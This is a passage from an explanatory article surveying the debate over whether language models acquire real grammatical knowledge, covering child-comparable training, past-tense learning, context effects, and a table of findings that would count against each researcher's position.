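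Researchers have therefore trained models on less text. Mahowald and colleagues cite one that scored 86% on BLiMP, close to the human 89%, after training on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. That is encouraging, but the hand-written rules scored 84%, so the score is weak evidence of how the model succeeds.

Models can also differ from children in when they learn a rule. Children learn to add "-ed" to form the past tense by about the age of three, when they know around 300 verbs. A neural model that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues discuss learned the rule from more than 3,000 verbs. To resemble a child, a model would have to learn things at a similar stage, as well as from a similar amount of language.

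Lappin thinks that models match or exceed people on agreement but process language in strikingly different ways. In one example, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed people and models an image before they rated a sentence. The image moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale but had little such effect on people's. Lappin suggests that models retain information that people filter out. This difference is in how context affects judgments, so it doesn't show that a model lacks the subject rule.

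The same distinction applies to a thought experiment that Philip Resnik offers in reply to Futrell and Mahowald. Resnik asks why, if aliens learned to produce English by reading everything ever written, anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Perhaps nobody should, but the aliens would still know English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that studying the aliens would still be informative, as studying sharks would be for scientists who had only studied how dolphins catch prey.

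Millière thinks language models are most promising as simplified learners. Researchers can control all the text a model is trained on, which they can't do with the language a child hears, and then test what the model has learned. This could show which parts of grammar a learner can acquire without innate knowledge of grammar, though Millière considers the evidence so far tentative.

### What would count against each position

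Several of these positions are compatible with one another, so a single result is unlikely to settle the debate. Each makes a claim that evidence could still undermine:

| Position | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Mahowald and colleagues: models have formal competence in English | Current models fall to chance when a test removes both familiar wording and positional shortcuts |
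| Futrell and Mahowald: models have learned real linguistic structure | Simple shortcuts predict models' choices in new sentences better than grammatical rules do |
| Piantadosi: models are better theories of human language than generative ones | A generative grammar predicts people's judgments of new constructions where the models fail |
| Katzir, and Fox and Katzir: models don't distinguish grammatical from likely | A model has a signal for grammaticality that is separate from likelihood, and uses it to choose words |
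| Lan and colleagues: networks can help show what children must bring to learning | Different networks without built-in grammar learn very different things from the same text |
| Vázquez Martínez and colleagues: high benchmark scores don't establish grammar | The same models do equally well on varied sentences that defeat every simple baseline |
| Lappin: models process language differently from people | Models and people show the same errors and context effects across many constructions |
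| Millière: models can help test theories of learning | Conclusions from models trained on realistic input repeatedly fail to hold for children |

Li and Kim's probe detected a signal for grammaticality that is largely separate from likelihood, which is half of the evidence that would count against Katzir. The remaining step is to change that signal inside a model and test whether the model then chooses different words.
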